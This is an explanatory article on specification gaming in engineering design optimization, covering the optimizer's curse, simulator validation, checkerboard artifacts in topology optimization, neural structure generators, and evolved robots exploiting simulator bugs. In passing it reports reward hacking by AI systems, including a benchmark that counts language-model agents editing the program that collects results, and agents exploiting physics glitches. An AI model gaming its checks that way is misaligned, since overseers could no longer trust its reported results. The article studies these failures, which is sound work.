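# Specification gaming and oversight in AI-driven engineering design

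## How software designs objects, and what specification gaming means here

In generative design, an engineer states the goals and limits for a part, a circuit or a wing, and software searches for the design with the best score instead of drawing one the engineer specifies. The score, called the objective, is a number the program tries to raise or lower, such as weight, stiffness or drag. Specification gaming means scoring well on the objective as written while missing what the engineer wanted. Many papers call it reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In design work, it usually happens when the objective has a flaw and the search runs long enough to reach a design that exploits it.

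### The design loop

Suppose an engineer wants the lightest steel bracket that holds a shelf with 20 kilograms of books and sags by less than 2 millimeters. An optimizer, meaning any program that searches for designs that score better on an objective, generates a candidate bracket, and a simulator computes how it would perform. For a bracket, the usual method is finite element analysis (FEA), which divides the part into many small elements and computes stress and deformation for a load case, one combination of forces and supports. For a wing, it is computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which computes the flow of air around the shape. Some projects instead build each candidate and measure it on a test rig. In either case, the optimizer uses the resulting score to choose the next candidate. This loop often repeats thousands of times, and nobody looks at most of the candidates.

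Optimizers differ in how they use the score. Topology optimization calculates where to put material within a given space. It typically computes how adding or removing a little material at each point would change the objective, then adjusts the whole layout at once. An evolutionary algorithm uses a cruder method, keeping the best-scoring designs, varying them at random and repeating. It needs only a score, so it works with almost any simulator or physical test rig. A language-model agent is a language model with tools. It can write code, run the simulator, read the results and decide what to try next. When the simulator is slow, any of these programs may use a surrogate model, which is a fast, learned approximation of it.

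*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these pieces in one loop. Thirty-eight numbers describe each wing, and the objective is its ratio of lift to drag, averaged over three flight speeds. A surrogate estimates that ratio in about a second, while CFD takes around 30 processor-core hours, so each search may use the surrogate 4,096 times but CFD only 32 times. Of 6,629 requests for a CFD score, 4,009 produced none, mostly because the software could not build a mesh around the wing, or because the flow calculation crashed or ran out of time. The surrogate still returns a score for wings on which CFD fails, and often a high one. An optimizer can therefore keep raising its score in a region where there is no CFD result to check it against, although, as Yang and colleagues point out, a failed calculation does not prove that a wing would fly badly.

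### What counts as gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the brick over instead, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the specification, because the learning algorithm worked as intended. They add that a weaker algorithm might never find the flip, so a small mistake in the specification can stay harmless until someone uses a better algorithm.

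Gamed designs arise either when the evaluator computes the wrong answer or when the objective or constraints omit something the engineer wanted. If the elements in the bracket simulation are too coarse, the program underestimates the stress at a sharp inside corner, so brackets with sharp corners score better than they should and the search favors them. Even if the simulation is accurate, the lightest bracket may have screw holes that a screwdriver can't reach, because the engineer didn't specify that someone must be able to install it.

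A better simulator would fix the sharp corner but not the screw holes. Loading a real bracket until it bends would expose the bad stress calculation, but the fault in the screw holes goes unnoticed until someone checks for something the score doesn't include. *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between robot failures. When the simulated motion is wrong, the paper recommends replaying the same commands on the hardware and comparing the responses. When the simulator counts successes that fail in reality, it recommends auditing the definition of success and rewriting it.

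*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, divides the subject differently. It separates flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments, and places both simulator glitches and unwritten constraints in the environment category. It calls the boundary between the two categories fuzzy. The line between a wrong evaluator and an incomplete objective is fuzzy too. If a bracket simulation ignores sideways forces, one person might call that bad physics and another a forgotten load case.

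A program can game a specification without intending to. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the dungeon game NetHack that stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of progressing, and remark that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". An evolutionary algorithm that varies brackets at random has no intent either. Purpose is harder to dismiss with language-model agents, and some researchers do consider it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on engineering work, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show the purpose, such as editing the program that collects the results. It records ambiguous specification gaming separately. That rule is sensible for judging an agent's conduct, but the agent's purpose makes no difference to the safety of the person under the shelf. A definition based only on the design and its score also covers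 every kind of optimizer.

A design can be strange without gaming its specification. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that was so unconventional that some players suspected an operator's error. It helped AlphaGo win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped brick at opposite ends of one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Engineers are somewhat better off because they can build and test the design. If an odd-looking bracket carries its load, the oddness is not a defect. But a load test shows only that the bracket carries the load, so the owner must still judge whether it does everything they wanted.

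### Why search finds errors

A simulator can be right on average and still mislead whoever picks the design with the top score. Write the score of each design as

score = true performance + error

and suppose that all the designs are equally good, while the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. For a design picked in advance, the score is right on average. For the top scorer it is too high, because when merit is equal only a lucky error can put a design on top. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name.

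| Designs compared | Average excess of the winner's score over its true performance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*s* |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87*s* |

The values for 3 and 10 come from Smith and Winkler's example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The values for larger numbers follow from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which gives an excess of about (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations for *n* designs. If the simulator's estimates of bracket strength have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the highest-scoring of ten equally strong brackets looks about 8 percent stronger than it is, and the highest-scoring of a million looks about 24 percent stronger.

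That is undesirable but manageable, because the excess grows slowly with the number of designs and an ordinary safety factor of 1.5 would cover it. Real errors, however, are seldom this regular.

Ben-Haim proves part of the result assuming only that each design's error averages zero. The top-scoring design scores at least as high as the truly best design and has at most as much merit, so its excess (score minus merit) is at least as large as the best design's. Which design is truly best does not depend on the errors, so that design's excess averages zero. The top scorer's average excess is therefore zero or more, even if the errors depend on one another.

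The excess is smaller when designs differ in merit, because luck has less effect on which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their 2006 paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. The excess falls from 0.85*s* for equal options to 0.54*s* at a spacing of one standard deviation, 0.21*s* at two and 0.07*s* at three. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22*s* for a spacing of one standard deviation, which was far too low.) This only partly reduces the problem in design work, since a long search discards the poor candidates early and probably spends most of its time among near-equals.

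The excess is also smaller when designs share errors. Suppose two options are equally good and each score is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one score is too high, and the chooser takes that option. If the errors are always identical, the chance is 50 percent and the bias disappears. A million small variants of one bracket share most of their errors, so they amount to far fewer than a million independent draws. But sharing does not remove an error that is consistently in one direction. A simulation that assumes stiffer steel than the shop uses overrates every bracket, and that excess does not come from selection.

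The problem is worse if errors are larger in some regions than in others, or if they are rare and huge. Yang and colleagues report that their surrogate's error varies most for wings unlike its training data, and optimization tends to lead to such wings. As an example of rare, huge errors, suppose a software bug gives one design in 10,000 an absurdly good score. An engineer who checks ten random designs has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one of these, so the simulator will probably pass the check. But a random search through a million designs will find about a hundred of them and return one as the winner.

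If all the brackets really are equal, an inflated score doesn't cost the engineer any performance. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measured the more serious loss, which is the performance given up when a simple, low-compute simulator picks the wrong design. Flynn studied genetic circuits, in which DNA parts act as logic gates inside living cells. He scored all 21,362 designs in a restricted space with the simple simulator and with more detailed reference models, then compared the simple simulator's pick with the best design available, on a scale from 0 (the best) to 1 (the worst). The average loss over 72 cases was 0.369, and only 6 cases had none. For one yeast library, the loss was 0.113 when the reference measured signal quality, which the simple simulator models crudely, but 0.801 when it measured the burden on the cell's growth, which the simple simulator leaves out entirely.

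Flynn also tested whether more searching makes this worse, using language models to propose the circuits. For one library and circuit type, Flynn scored the same proposals and choices against two references. Against growth burden, the loss rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search went on. Against a measure of signal separation, on which the low-compute simulator's top design was also the true best, the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.199. This is only one matched comparison, and the reference models are built on laboratory measurements of individual gates, not tests of whole circuits. Still, it cleanly shows that extra search helps when the score ranks the right design first and can hurt when it does not.

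Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy estimate and adjusting it toward the value expected beforehand. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, which is a fair question for a shape nobody has seen before. Flynn found that a simpler method was effective, which was to reserve about a third of the computing budget for re-scoring the lower-compute simulator's leading designs with the better model. This cut the average excess loss from 0.305 to 0.016, although Flynn chose the fraction using the same data used to judge it.

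### Verification, validation and the gap to reality

Engineers had procedures for checking simulators long before language models existed. Verification checks whether the computer solved the equations correctly, and validation checks whether the equations describe the real object. The NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment*, part of a CFD guide on NASA's website, describes verification as "solving the equations right", and the Alliance's *Validation Assessment* describes validation as "solving the right equations".

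For the shelf bracket, the engineer can do all the verification at a desk. The engineer runs the FEA program on a plain straight beam, for which textbooks give the exact sag, and checks that the answers match. Then the engineer halves the size of the elements in the bracket model and checks whether the computed stress stays about the same. If it keeps rising at the inside corner, the earlier number was an artifact of the coarse elements. For validation, the engineer screws a real bracket to a wall, hangs weights on it and measures how far it sags.

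The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a design performs in simulation and how it performs when built. If the program predicts 1.8 millimeters of sag and the real bracket sags 3, the steel may be thinner than its nominal size, or the screws may shift in the plaster while the simulation holds them rigid. Verification would not reveal that the screws shift, because the program correctly solved equations in which they are fixed.

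Repeating a calculation does not show that it is physically accurate either. Yang and colleagues rebuilt their CFD system on a new machine, re-ran the simulation of a previously recorded wing and got the same score, 33.4018. They say their consistency checks do not independently validate the aerodynamics.

Validation also covers only a limited range of uses, and this matters most for automated search. According to the NPARC Alliance, a CFD code can be validated only for a range of applications with experimental data, not as a whole, and use beyond that range counts as "prediction". NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the domain of validation as the inputs for which the model's responses compare favorably with the data or knowledge chosen as a reference. If an engineer has checked a program against load tests of ten ordinary L-shaped brackets, its domain of validation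 is limited to L-shaped brackets. If the optimizer then returns a thin lattice of struts, those tests are weak evidence of the program's accuracy on the lattice, however well its results matched them.

Even a new test on the lattice would not show whether a screwdriver can reach the screw holes. Validation checks the quantities a model computes against reality, and screwdriver access is not one of them. Someone has to notice that requirement and write it down, or try to install the finished bracket.

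## Topology optimization and the checkerboards that only look stiff

In the 1990s, engineers worked out that topology optimization kept filling parts of its designs with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares because the simulator overestimated the pattern's stiffness. The method also suffers from incomplete objectives, because the stiffest structure for one load can collapse under another load that nobody entered.

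### The standard problem

The usual task is to find the stiffest structure that a fixed amount of material can make. The engineer marks out a region, divides it into finite elements, enters the supports and loads, and sets a material budget, such as 30 percent of the region's volume. The program then chooses a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid) for every element to minimize the compliance *C*, a measure of the work done by the loads. To calculate *C*, it multiplies each force by the distance its point of application moves in the force's direction, then adds up the results.

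minimize *C* = **f**ᵀ**u**, subject to **K**(ρ)**u** = **f**, total material ≤ budget, and 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1

Here **f** lists the forces, **u** lists the displacements, and **K** is the stiffness matrix, which the finite element program assembles from the stiffness of each element. If a 200-newton load pushes a shelf bracket down by 1.8 millimeters, the compliance is 360 newton-millimeters. A stiffer bracket sags less and has a lower compliance.

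Nobody wants a bracket made of 40 percent metal. The program allows intermediate densities because it improves the layout by small adjustments, and an element that must be either solid or empty can't change by a small amount. Methods that allow only solid or empty elements often fail on large problems. To steer the result back toward solid and empty, the program uses a penalized stiffness rule, which Lutheran, Das and Tabarraei (2026), in *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization*, give in its common form:

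*E* = *E*min + ρ^*p* (*E*0 − *E*min)

*E*0 is the stiffness of the solid material and *p* is the penalty, often 3. *E*min is a tiny stiffness given to empty elements, because the equations may have no unique solution without it. *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (2020) sets *E*min to a billionth of *E*0.

With *p* = 3, a half-dense element has half the weight of a solid one but only 0.5³, or one eighth, of its stiffness. If the program spreads the metal for one solid bar over two half-dense bars side by side, the pair has 2 × 1/8, or a quarter, of the solid bar's stiffness. With *p* = 1, the two designs would be equally stiff, and nothing would penalize large gray areas.

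### Why a checkerboard scores well

The simplest element for a flat structure is a square with a node at each corner. The program computes how far the nodes move and interpolates between them, so an element's edges always stay straight. Forces pass between elements only through shared nodes.

In a checkerboard, two solid squares and two empty ones meet at every node, with the solid squares diagonally opposite each other. Suppose the whole sheet stretches evenly. Each solid square then pulls on its four nodes, with equal and opposite pulls at opposite corners. At half of the nodes, one solid square pulls with its lower-left corner and the other with its upper-right corner, so the two pulls cancel. At the other half, the solid squares lie along the other diagonal, and their pulls cancel in the same way. Every node is therefore in balance, and each solid square deforms exactly as it would inside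 a solid sheet.

Half of the squares therefore have full stiffness and the other half have practically none. The checkerboard's computed stiffness, for stretching in any direction and for shear, is half that of solid material.

A real checkerboard with truly empty squares would have no useful stiffness. Squares that touch only at a corner share no area, so any force between them would produce infinite stress. In the exact equations of elasticity, the squares can pull apart at the corner without storing any energy. The four-node element does not capture this because the severe deformation would occur near the corner, inside the element, where the program only interpolates.

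The optimizer can fill a region with half the material of a solid by making it a uniform gray or a checkerboard. The gray has a calculated stiffness one eighth that of the solid, while the checkerboard's is one half. The penalty on intermediate densities doesn't discourage the checkerboard, since every square is fully solid or fully empty. Parallel bars would also have a calculated stiffness of one half along their length, but almost none across it. The checkerboard's advantage is largest where the material has to carry load in two directions.

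*Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reports that people once took checkerboards for some kind of optimal microstructure. In 1995, Díaz and Sigmund compared the computed stiffness of checkerboards with that of evenly distributed material and concluded that the checkerboards' stiffness was artificial. According to Sigmund and Petersson, Jog and Haber also traced the patterns to bad numerical modeling in 1996. An odd result can be a discovery, as Move 37 was, but this one came from the finite elements used in the analysis.

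*HoneyTop90* (2022) compares beams optimized using square and hexagonal elements, with *p* = 3, material limited to half the region's volume, and no other correction. The square elements produced checkerboards on both a coarse and a fine mesh. The hexagonal ones did not, because neighboring hexagons always share a whole edge.

The mesh check described earlier for the shelf bracket can miss this error if the engineer reruns the whole optimization on the finer mesh. The optimizer can then produce a finer checkerboard whose squares are again one element wide, which brings the false stiffness back to one half. The check exposes the error if the engineer keeps the original checkerboard and divides each square into four elements, because the material near the corners can then deform and the computed stiffness drops.

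### Finer meshes and one-node hinges

Even without checkerboards, the optimized design can depend on the mesh. Sigmund and Petersson show a standard test beam optimized with 600 elements and again with 5,400. The finer mesh gives a different structure with many more thin members, when it should give the same structure with smoother edges. This happens because replacing a few large holes with many small ones, at the same total volume, generally improves the score. The underlying mathematical problem often has no best design, because a still finer one is always better.

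Thin members are a different kind of fault from the checkerboard, because their extra stiffness is largely real. A more accurate element wouldn't help, since the objective omits the cost of making a hundred struts and the risk that thin ones will buckle. Sometimes the thin members don't even add stiffness. Under a simple pull in one direction, one thick bar is exactly as stiff as several thin bars with the same total cross-section, so both designs score the same even though an engineer has reason to prefer the thick bar.

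One-node hinges also exploit the corner contact. They appear in designs for compliant mechanisms, which are one-piece devices that move by bending, such as plastic tweezers. The objective is typically the motion at the output for a given push at the input, so a joint that transmits force and turns freely is valuable. In the simulator, two solid squares that share a single node form such a joint, because the node transmits force but has no width with which to resist rotation. Nobody can manufacture a hinge of zero width. A hinge thick enough to survive resists bending, so the device moves less than the simulation predicted. If the hinge is very thin, nearly all the bending concentrates there and it may soon crack.

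### Repairs and their costs

The worst repair is to smooth the picture after the optimization. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because it ignores the underlying problem, and they warned in 1998 that many commercial post-processing programs did it automatically. Smoothing turns each corner contact into a small, plausible-looking neck of metal, so the engineer sees a design that the simulator never evaluated. The other repairs change the calculation or the set of designs it allows.

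| Repair | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Elements with 8 or 9 nodes | Model corner contacts better | Much more computing time, and checkerboards can return at high *p* |
| Hexagonal elements | Rule out contact at a single corner | No minimum width for members |
| Limit on total perimeter | Restricts the amount of edge, and so the number of small holes | Trial and error to find the limit; some very thin bars remain |
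| Limit on how fast density changes | Sets a minimum width for members | Up to two extra constraints per element |
| Sensitivity filter | Averages the computed effect of changing each element with that of its neighbors | The optimizer no longer follows the true slope of its objective |
| Density filter | Averages the densities themselves | Gray edges |
| Robust formulation | Also scores thinner and thicker versions of the design | Up to three simulations per step |

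Higher-order elements don't fully solve the checkerboard problem. Sigmund and Petersson cite an example in which 8- or 9-node elements prevented checkerboards only when the penalty exponent *p* was below 2.29. The usual value is 3, so an engineer who relies on these elements may have to weaken the penalty that discourages gray areas of intermediate density.

Filters have been more practical. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) names the sensitivity and density filters as the two traditional remedies in density-based work. A density filter replaces each element's density with a weighted average over nearby elements, with weights that fall to zero at a chosen radius. If the radius is 1.5 element widths, the element itself has weight 1, its four edge neighbors 0.33 each, and its four diagonal neighbors 0.06 each. Filtering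 a checkerboard then gives the solid squares a density of 0.48 and the empty ones 0.52, an almost uniform gray. With *p* = 3, the pattern's computed stiffness falls from 0.5 to about 0.126 of the solid value, so the checkerboard no longer offers any advantage in the optimization.

The filter radius also sets a minimum length scale, because the filter blurs away members much thinner than the radius. An engineer can match the radius to the narrowest strut the shop can make. But the filter leaves a gray border around every strut, where the material adds weight but little stiffness. Someone must eventually decide which gray elements become metal. That decision changes the design, so the final score describes the earlier version unless the program simulates the design again.

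A sensitivity filter averages the computed benefit of changing the densities, rather than the densities themselves. Sigmund and Petersson recommend it as simple and fast, but they call it purely heuristic. They also criticize heuristic methods in general, because one "simply produces pictures that people want to see" without knowing which mathematical problem the methods solve. The theory has since improved. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022), which studies the penalized rule, states that suitable restrictions guarantee that a locally best design exists and prevent checkerboards from persisting as the mesh becomes finer. This supports using the restricted problem, but it doesn't justify every shortcut a program might use.

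Robust formulations go further. At each step, the program optimizes the worst score among three versions of the design: the original, an eroded version with a thin layer removed from every edge, and a dilated version with a thin layer added. Erosion cuts a one-node hinge in two and ruins the mechanism's score, so the optimizer must find a joint thick enough to survive. This also protects against a printer or mill that leaves slightly too much or too little material. For pure stiffness, the eroded version always scores worst because it has the least material, so the program only needs to simulate that version. Mechanisms generally need all three, and the original design usually performs somewhat worse in simulation than it would if it were optimized alone.

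### A load that nobody entered

None of these repairs adds a missing requirement. Suppose a machine presses down with 4,000 newtons at a point 1 meter above the floor, and the design can use at most 400,000 cubic millimeters of steel, about 3 kilograms. For that load alone, the stiffest structure is a straight vertical post, because it takes the force to the floor by the shortest route. A square post using all the steel is 20 millimeters wide and shortens by 0.05 millimeters under the load. The stress is 10 megapascals, far below the roughly 250 megapascals at which ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently.

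Then somebody leans on the machine with a sideways force of 200 newtons, 5 percent of the vertical load. The post is fixed at its base and free at its top, so it bends. The optimizer's linear calculation gives a sideways movement of 25 millimeters and a peak stress of 160 megapascals, which still looks safe. But the machine's weight now acts off-center and bends the post further. When the calculation includes this effect, the top moves about 63 millimeters and the stress reaches about 350 megapascals, which makes the post yield.

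The post also buckles under a purely vertical load of about 6,600 newtons, at which the linear calculation gives a stress of only 16 megapascals. The compliance objective includes neither buckling nor failure under a sideways push, and the post is the best design for the problem as written.

The engineer can account for the sideways push by adding it as a second load case and telling the program to minimize either the sum of the two compliances, possibly weighted, or the larger of the two. For the post, the compliance is 200 newton-millimeters under the vertical load and 5,000 under the push, or 5,200 in total. The same steel could instead form two straight legs that meet at the top, each leaning 15 degrees from vertical. Treated as bars with hinged ends, the legs have a compliance of about 230 under the vertical load and 8 under the push, or 238 in total. The frame is about 13 percent less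 stiff vertically than the post, but the push moves its top by only 0.04 millimeters, and the highest stress under both loads together is about 13 megapascals.

But both legs lie in one plane, so the frame would be weak against a push from the front. Fixing that would take a third load case and probably a third leg. The extra simulation usually takes little computing time. Making a complete list of loads is harder, because it requires knowing how people will use, move and misuse the machine.

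A stress limit would not have made up for the missing load case, because the post's stress under the vertical load is 10 megapascals, far below any sensible limit. Stress limits help with local peaks, which compliance mostly misses because it adds up the deformation of the whole structure. A sharp inside corner can have a very high stress and barely change the compliance. The engineer can require every element to stay below a maximum stress under every load case, but this adds a huge number of constraints. Programs often merge them into one approximate measure, which can misjudge the peak.

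Accounting for fatigue, in which repeated loading slowly grows a crack, requires a lower stress limit and an estimate of how often each load will occur. Checking for buckling requires a separate calculation of the load at which the structure becomes unstable, and this calculation must be repeated as the design changes. Manufacturing limits depend on the process: a casting has to come out of its mold, a milling tool has to reach the surface, and a printed part may need support under its overhangs. Industrial optimizers such as Tosca can handle some of these requirements, but someone has to enter them. Similarly, even a physical strength test of an aircraft part reveals a weakness only if the test load exposes it.

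Language models can now write the load cases too. In *MechFoundry*, Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) gave an agent short descriptions of 50 objects, such as "a park bench", and had it decide how people use each one, where to support it and what loads to apply. Two panels of language-model reviewers graded the results, but human experts did not evaluate the simulations. With the strongest of the three operator models tested, both panels gave the supports and loads a high grade for only 24 of the 50 objects, and agreement between the panels was slight to fair.

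Luo and colleagues then optimized the shapes of 17 of the objects, each under the loads from its own session. The strain energy (the energy stored in the deformed material) fell to 38 percent of its initial value for a claw hammer and 42 percent for a school chair. Under a fixed load, lower strain energy means a stiffer object. The program achieved this partly by removing material from places that carried little load. A hammer's claw carries little load if the only load case is a blow to the hammer's face. Luo and colleagues limited how far the surface could move so that the objects stayed recognizable, which probably also limited the harm from any missing load. In a separate demonstration, an agent wrote nine load cases for the claw hammer in 30 seconds. The optimization could have used several load cases at once, but each object had only one.

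### Neural networks that draw the structure directly

A neural generator mostly skips the search. It learns from many structures that a conventional optimizer produced, then draws a layout for new loads and supports in about a second. Its training mainly rewards resemblance to the optimizer's solutions, but a layout can closely resemble a good structure without carrying the load. *Optimize Any Topology* (Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues, 2025) shows a generated structure that looks almost the same as the optimized one but fails because a little material is missing where it should meet its supports.

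Heyrani Nobari and colleagues trained their generator, OAT, on flat structures and counted a design as failed if its compliance was more than twice that of the conventional optimizer's design. On random problems, 39.2 percent of the designs failed. Ten steps of conventional optimization, starting from the generated layout, cut this to 15.9 percent. OAT's average compliance error had been 1.74 percent on an older benchmark, but that benchmark used a single force and only 42 arrangements of supports, so it was a poor guide to how often OAT would fail on more varied problems.

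*OAT3D* (Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to three dimensions and tested it on 2,000 problems. The paper also counted a design as failed if it used far too much material or if the simulation could not solve it. OAT3D's failure rate for a single attempt was 42.4 percent, compared with 87.0 to 99.5 percent for three versions of an earlier generator, NITO-3D. OAT3D's rate rose from 21.4 percent for problems with one loaded region to 64.7 percent for those with seven or more. Failures were also more common when little material was allowed, at about 72 percent for budgets of 5 to 10 percent of the design region's volume.

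A test for connectedness would miss most of OAT3D's failed designs, because they had an intact path from the loads to the supports. Chen and colleagues checked how much of the applied force acted on material with adequate support. From the shares they report, about 3 percent of all OAT3D designs had a broken or partly broken path, while about 39 percent had an intact path but were more than twice as compliant as the reference. For the largest version of NITO-3D, trained on the same data, about 44 percent had a broken or partly broken path.

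Conventional optimizers also produce designs with loose pieces. To build their training set, Chen and colleagues ran about 1.2 million random problems through an ordinary optimizer. They discarded 260,559 of the results, or 21 percent, because the structure had ten or more disconnected parts after they removed the low-density material. They later removed another 22,068 that lacked proper support. Random loads and supports are a harsher test than most engineering jobs, so these rates are a poor guide to normal use, but they show that training examples need checking too.

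Floating material, meaning pieces disconnected from the main structure, is a bigger problem in some other generators. Lutheran and colleagues trained a network on flat structures with a penalty for it. Their best model for steady loads still had a floating-material rate of 6.6 percent, apparently the share of 500 test designs that contained any. A clean-up step reduced the rate to 0.8 percent. Removing stray pixels doesn't fix a poor layout, so the share of designs whose compliance was off by more than 30 percent stayed at 2.2 percent.

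For loads that vary over time, the most accurate model had a median compliance error of only 0.22 percent, yet its floating-material rate was 48 percent. This is possible because a loose piece with no load on it barely affects compliance. It wastes some of the material budget, and the tiny stiffness of the empty elements holds it in place in the simulator. The average compliance errors are also lower than they would be for the full set of designs, because Lutheran and colleagues excluded errors above 100 percent, which they associate with disconnected or nearly empty structures. They say this affected very few samples.

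Other groups have tried different remedies. *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025) uses human labels to steer a generator away from isolated islands and broken members, and notes that weak or broken connections are harder to detect automatically than islands. *Trajectory-Aware Flow Matching for Topology Optimisation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on the optimizer's intermediate designs as well as its final ones, so that it learns something about how material moves toward a good layout.

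The simplest remedy is to generate several designs, simulate them all and keep the stiffest. For OAT3D, choosing the best of 32 reduced the failure rate to 19.85 percent. But choosing by stiffness alone leaves a small loophole, because it favors designs that use more material. Among the designs that passed, average material use rose from 2.18 percent below the budget with the best of two to 2.17 percent above it with the best of 32. Chen and colleagues warn readers to consider the two figures together.

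Refinement works better but loses most of the speed advantage. On the same hardware, conventional optimization took 54.9 seconds on average, while OAT3D generated one design in 1.2 seconds, about 45 times as fast. Taking the better of two designs and refining it with 15 steps of conventional optimization lowered the failure rate to 3.35 percent, but the whole process, including the simulations, was only 2.9 times as fast as conventional optimization alone.

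Even the designs that pass have been tested only under the loads in their own problem. Chen and colleagues allow loads on up to ten regions, but they apply all the forces at once, as a single load case. Lutheran and colleagues' network can accept only one load, so an engineer could not add the push on the machine as a second case.

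## Robots and vehicles evolved inside flawed simulators

A moving machine gives an optimizer more simulator errors to exploit than a bracket does. The simulator computes motion in thousands of small time steps, so an error in one step carries over into the next. It must also handle collisions, which are hard to model. Since the 1990s, researchers have used evolutionary algorithms to design robots' controllers (the programs that turn sensor readings into motor commands) and sometimes their bodies. When a search exploited the simulator, they usually fixed the bug, told colleagues the story and left it out of the paper. Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), with the people who submitted them as co-authors.

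### Free energy and vanishing forces

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the controller adjusts the pressure on the drums. The objective rewarded a quick stop that put little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

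The flaw was an overflow, in which a number too large for the memory allotted to it can roll over to zero. In a 16-bit counter, for example, 65,535 plus 1 gives 0. The evolved controllers braked so hard that the simulator sometimes computed a force of zero, which meant no stress and a perfect score. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator's physics. Lehman and colleagues do not describe his repair, but the usual one is to store the force in a format with a larger range and stop the program if a value exceeds it. Testing the simulator on ordinary landings would probably have missed the fault, because ordinary forces don't overflow.

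Karl Sims ran into a subtler error in the early 1990s, when he evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks to swim fast. His simulator first used the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each time step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the simplest form of the method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (2π*fh*)²

where *f* is the number of bounces per second and *h* is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains 4 percent in energy each second, which is easy to overlook. At ten bounces a second, its energy grows about 51-fold each second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but they benefited from the same kind of error. They twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds. Others, bred for jumping,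 knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a collision bug and threw them into the air. Sims patched these faults, and later creatures moved in ways that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues saved computing time by having their simulator use longer time steps for soft robots with fewer cells. The search rewarded travel across the ground, and it produced bodies of only a few cells. Their time steps were so long that the bottom cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, so the robots vibrated and drifted along without propelling themselves. The team raised the minimum body size, added damping at the ground and changed the rule for the time step.

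An engineer can check for this kind of exploit through verification, without building anything. A body's energy should never rise by more than the work its motors do, and a program can compare the two at every simulation step.

Reinforcement learning has produced similar exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders removed ramps from play by pushing them into a corner at a specific angle, which sent the ramps through the wall. In an earlier version, which had no outer boundary, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the area and penalizing agents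 for leaving it.

A simulator learned from data has weak spots too. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting a fireball, but this trick fails in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such tricks usually take the agent outside the training data. The wing surrogate had the same weakness.

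A search can also hide a simulator fault by working around it. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen noticed that evolving a controller for a simulated robot arm suddenly took five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers still reached their targets by slowly drawing the elbow back and whipping it forward so that inertia turned the whole robot. Anyone who checked only the final scores might have used that motion on a real arm with a working main motor.

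### Tall bodies that fall and robots that walk without feet

Before he evolved swimmers, Sims had trouble evolving creatures that could walk. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or a snakelike crawl. Instead, the creatures evolved tall, stiff bodies and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel farther.

Tall creatures could score well by falling over. If a uniform pole of height *H* falls flat while its foot stays in place, its center moves sideways by *H*/2, which over ten seconds is an average speed of *H*/20. A 20-meter pole therefore averages 1 meter per second, a slow walking pace, without any motors, and a taller pole averages more. The simulated physics was sound, since a real pole would fall the same way, but the objective was flawed because it didn't distinguish walking from falling. Sims fixed this by letting each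 creature settle at the start of the trial, before its movement counted.

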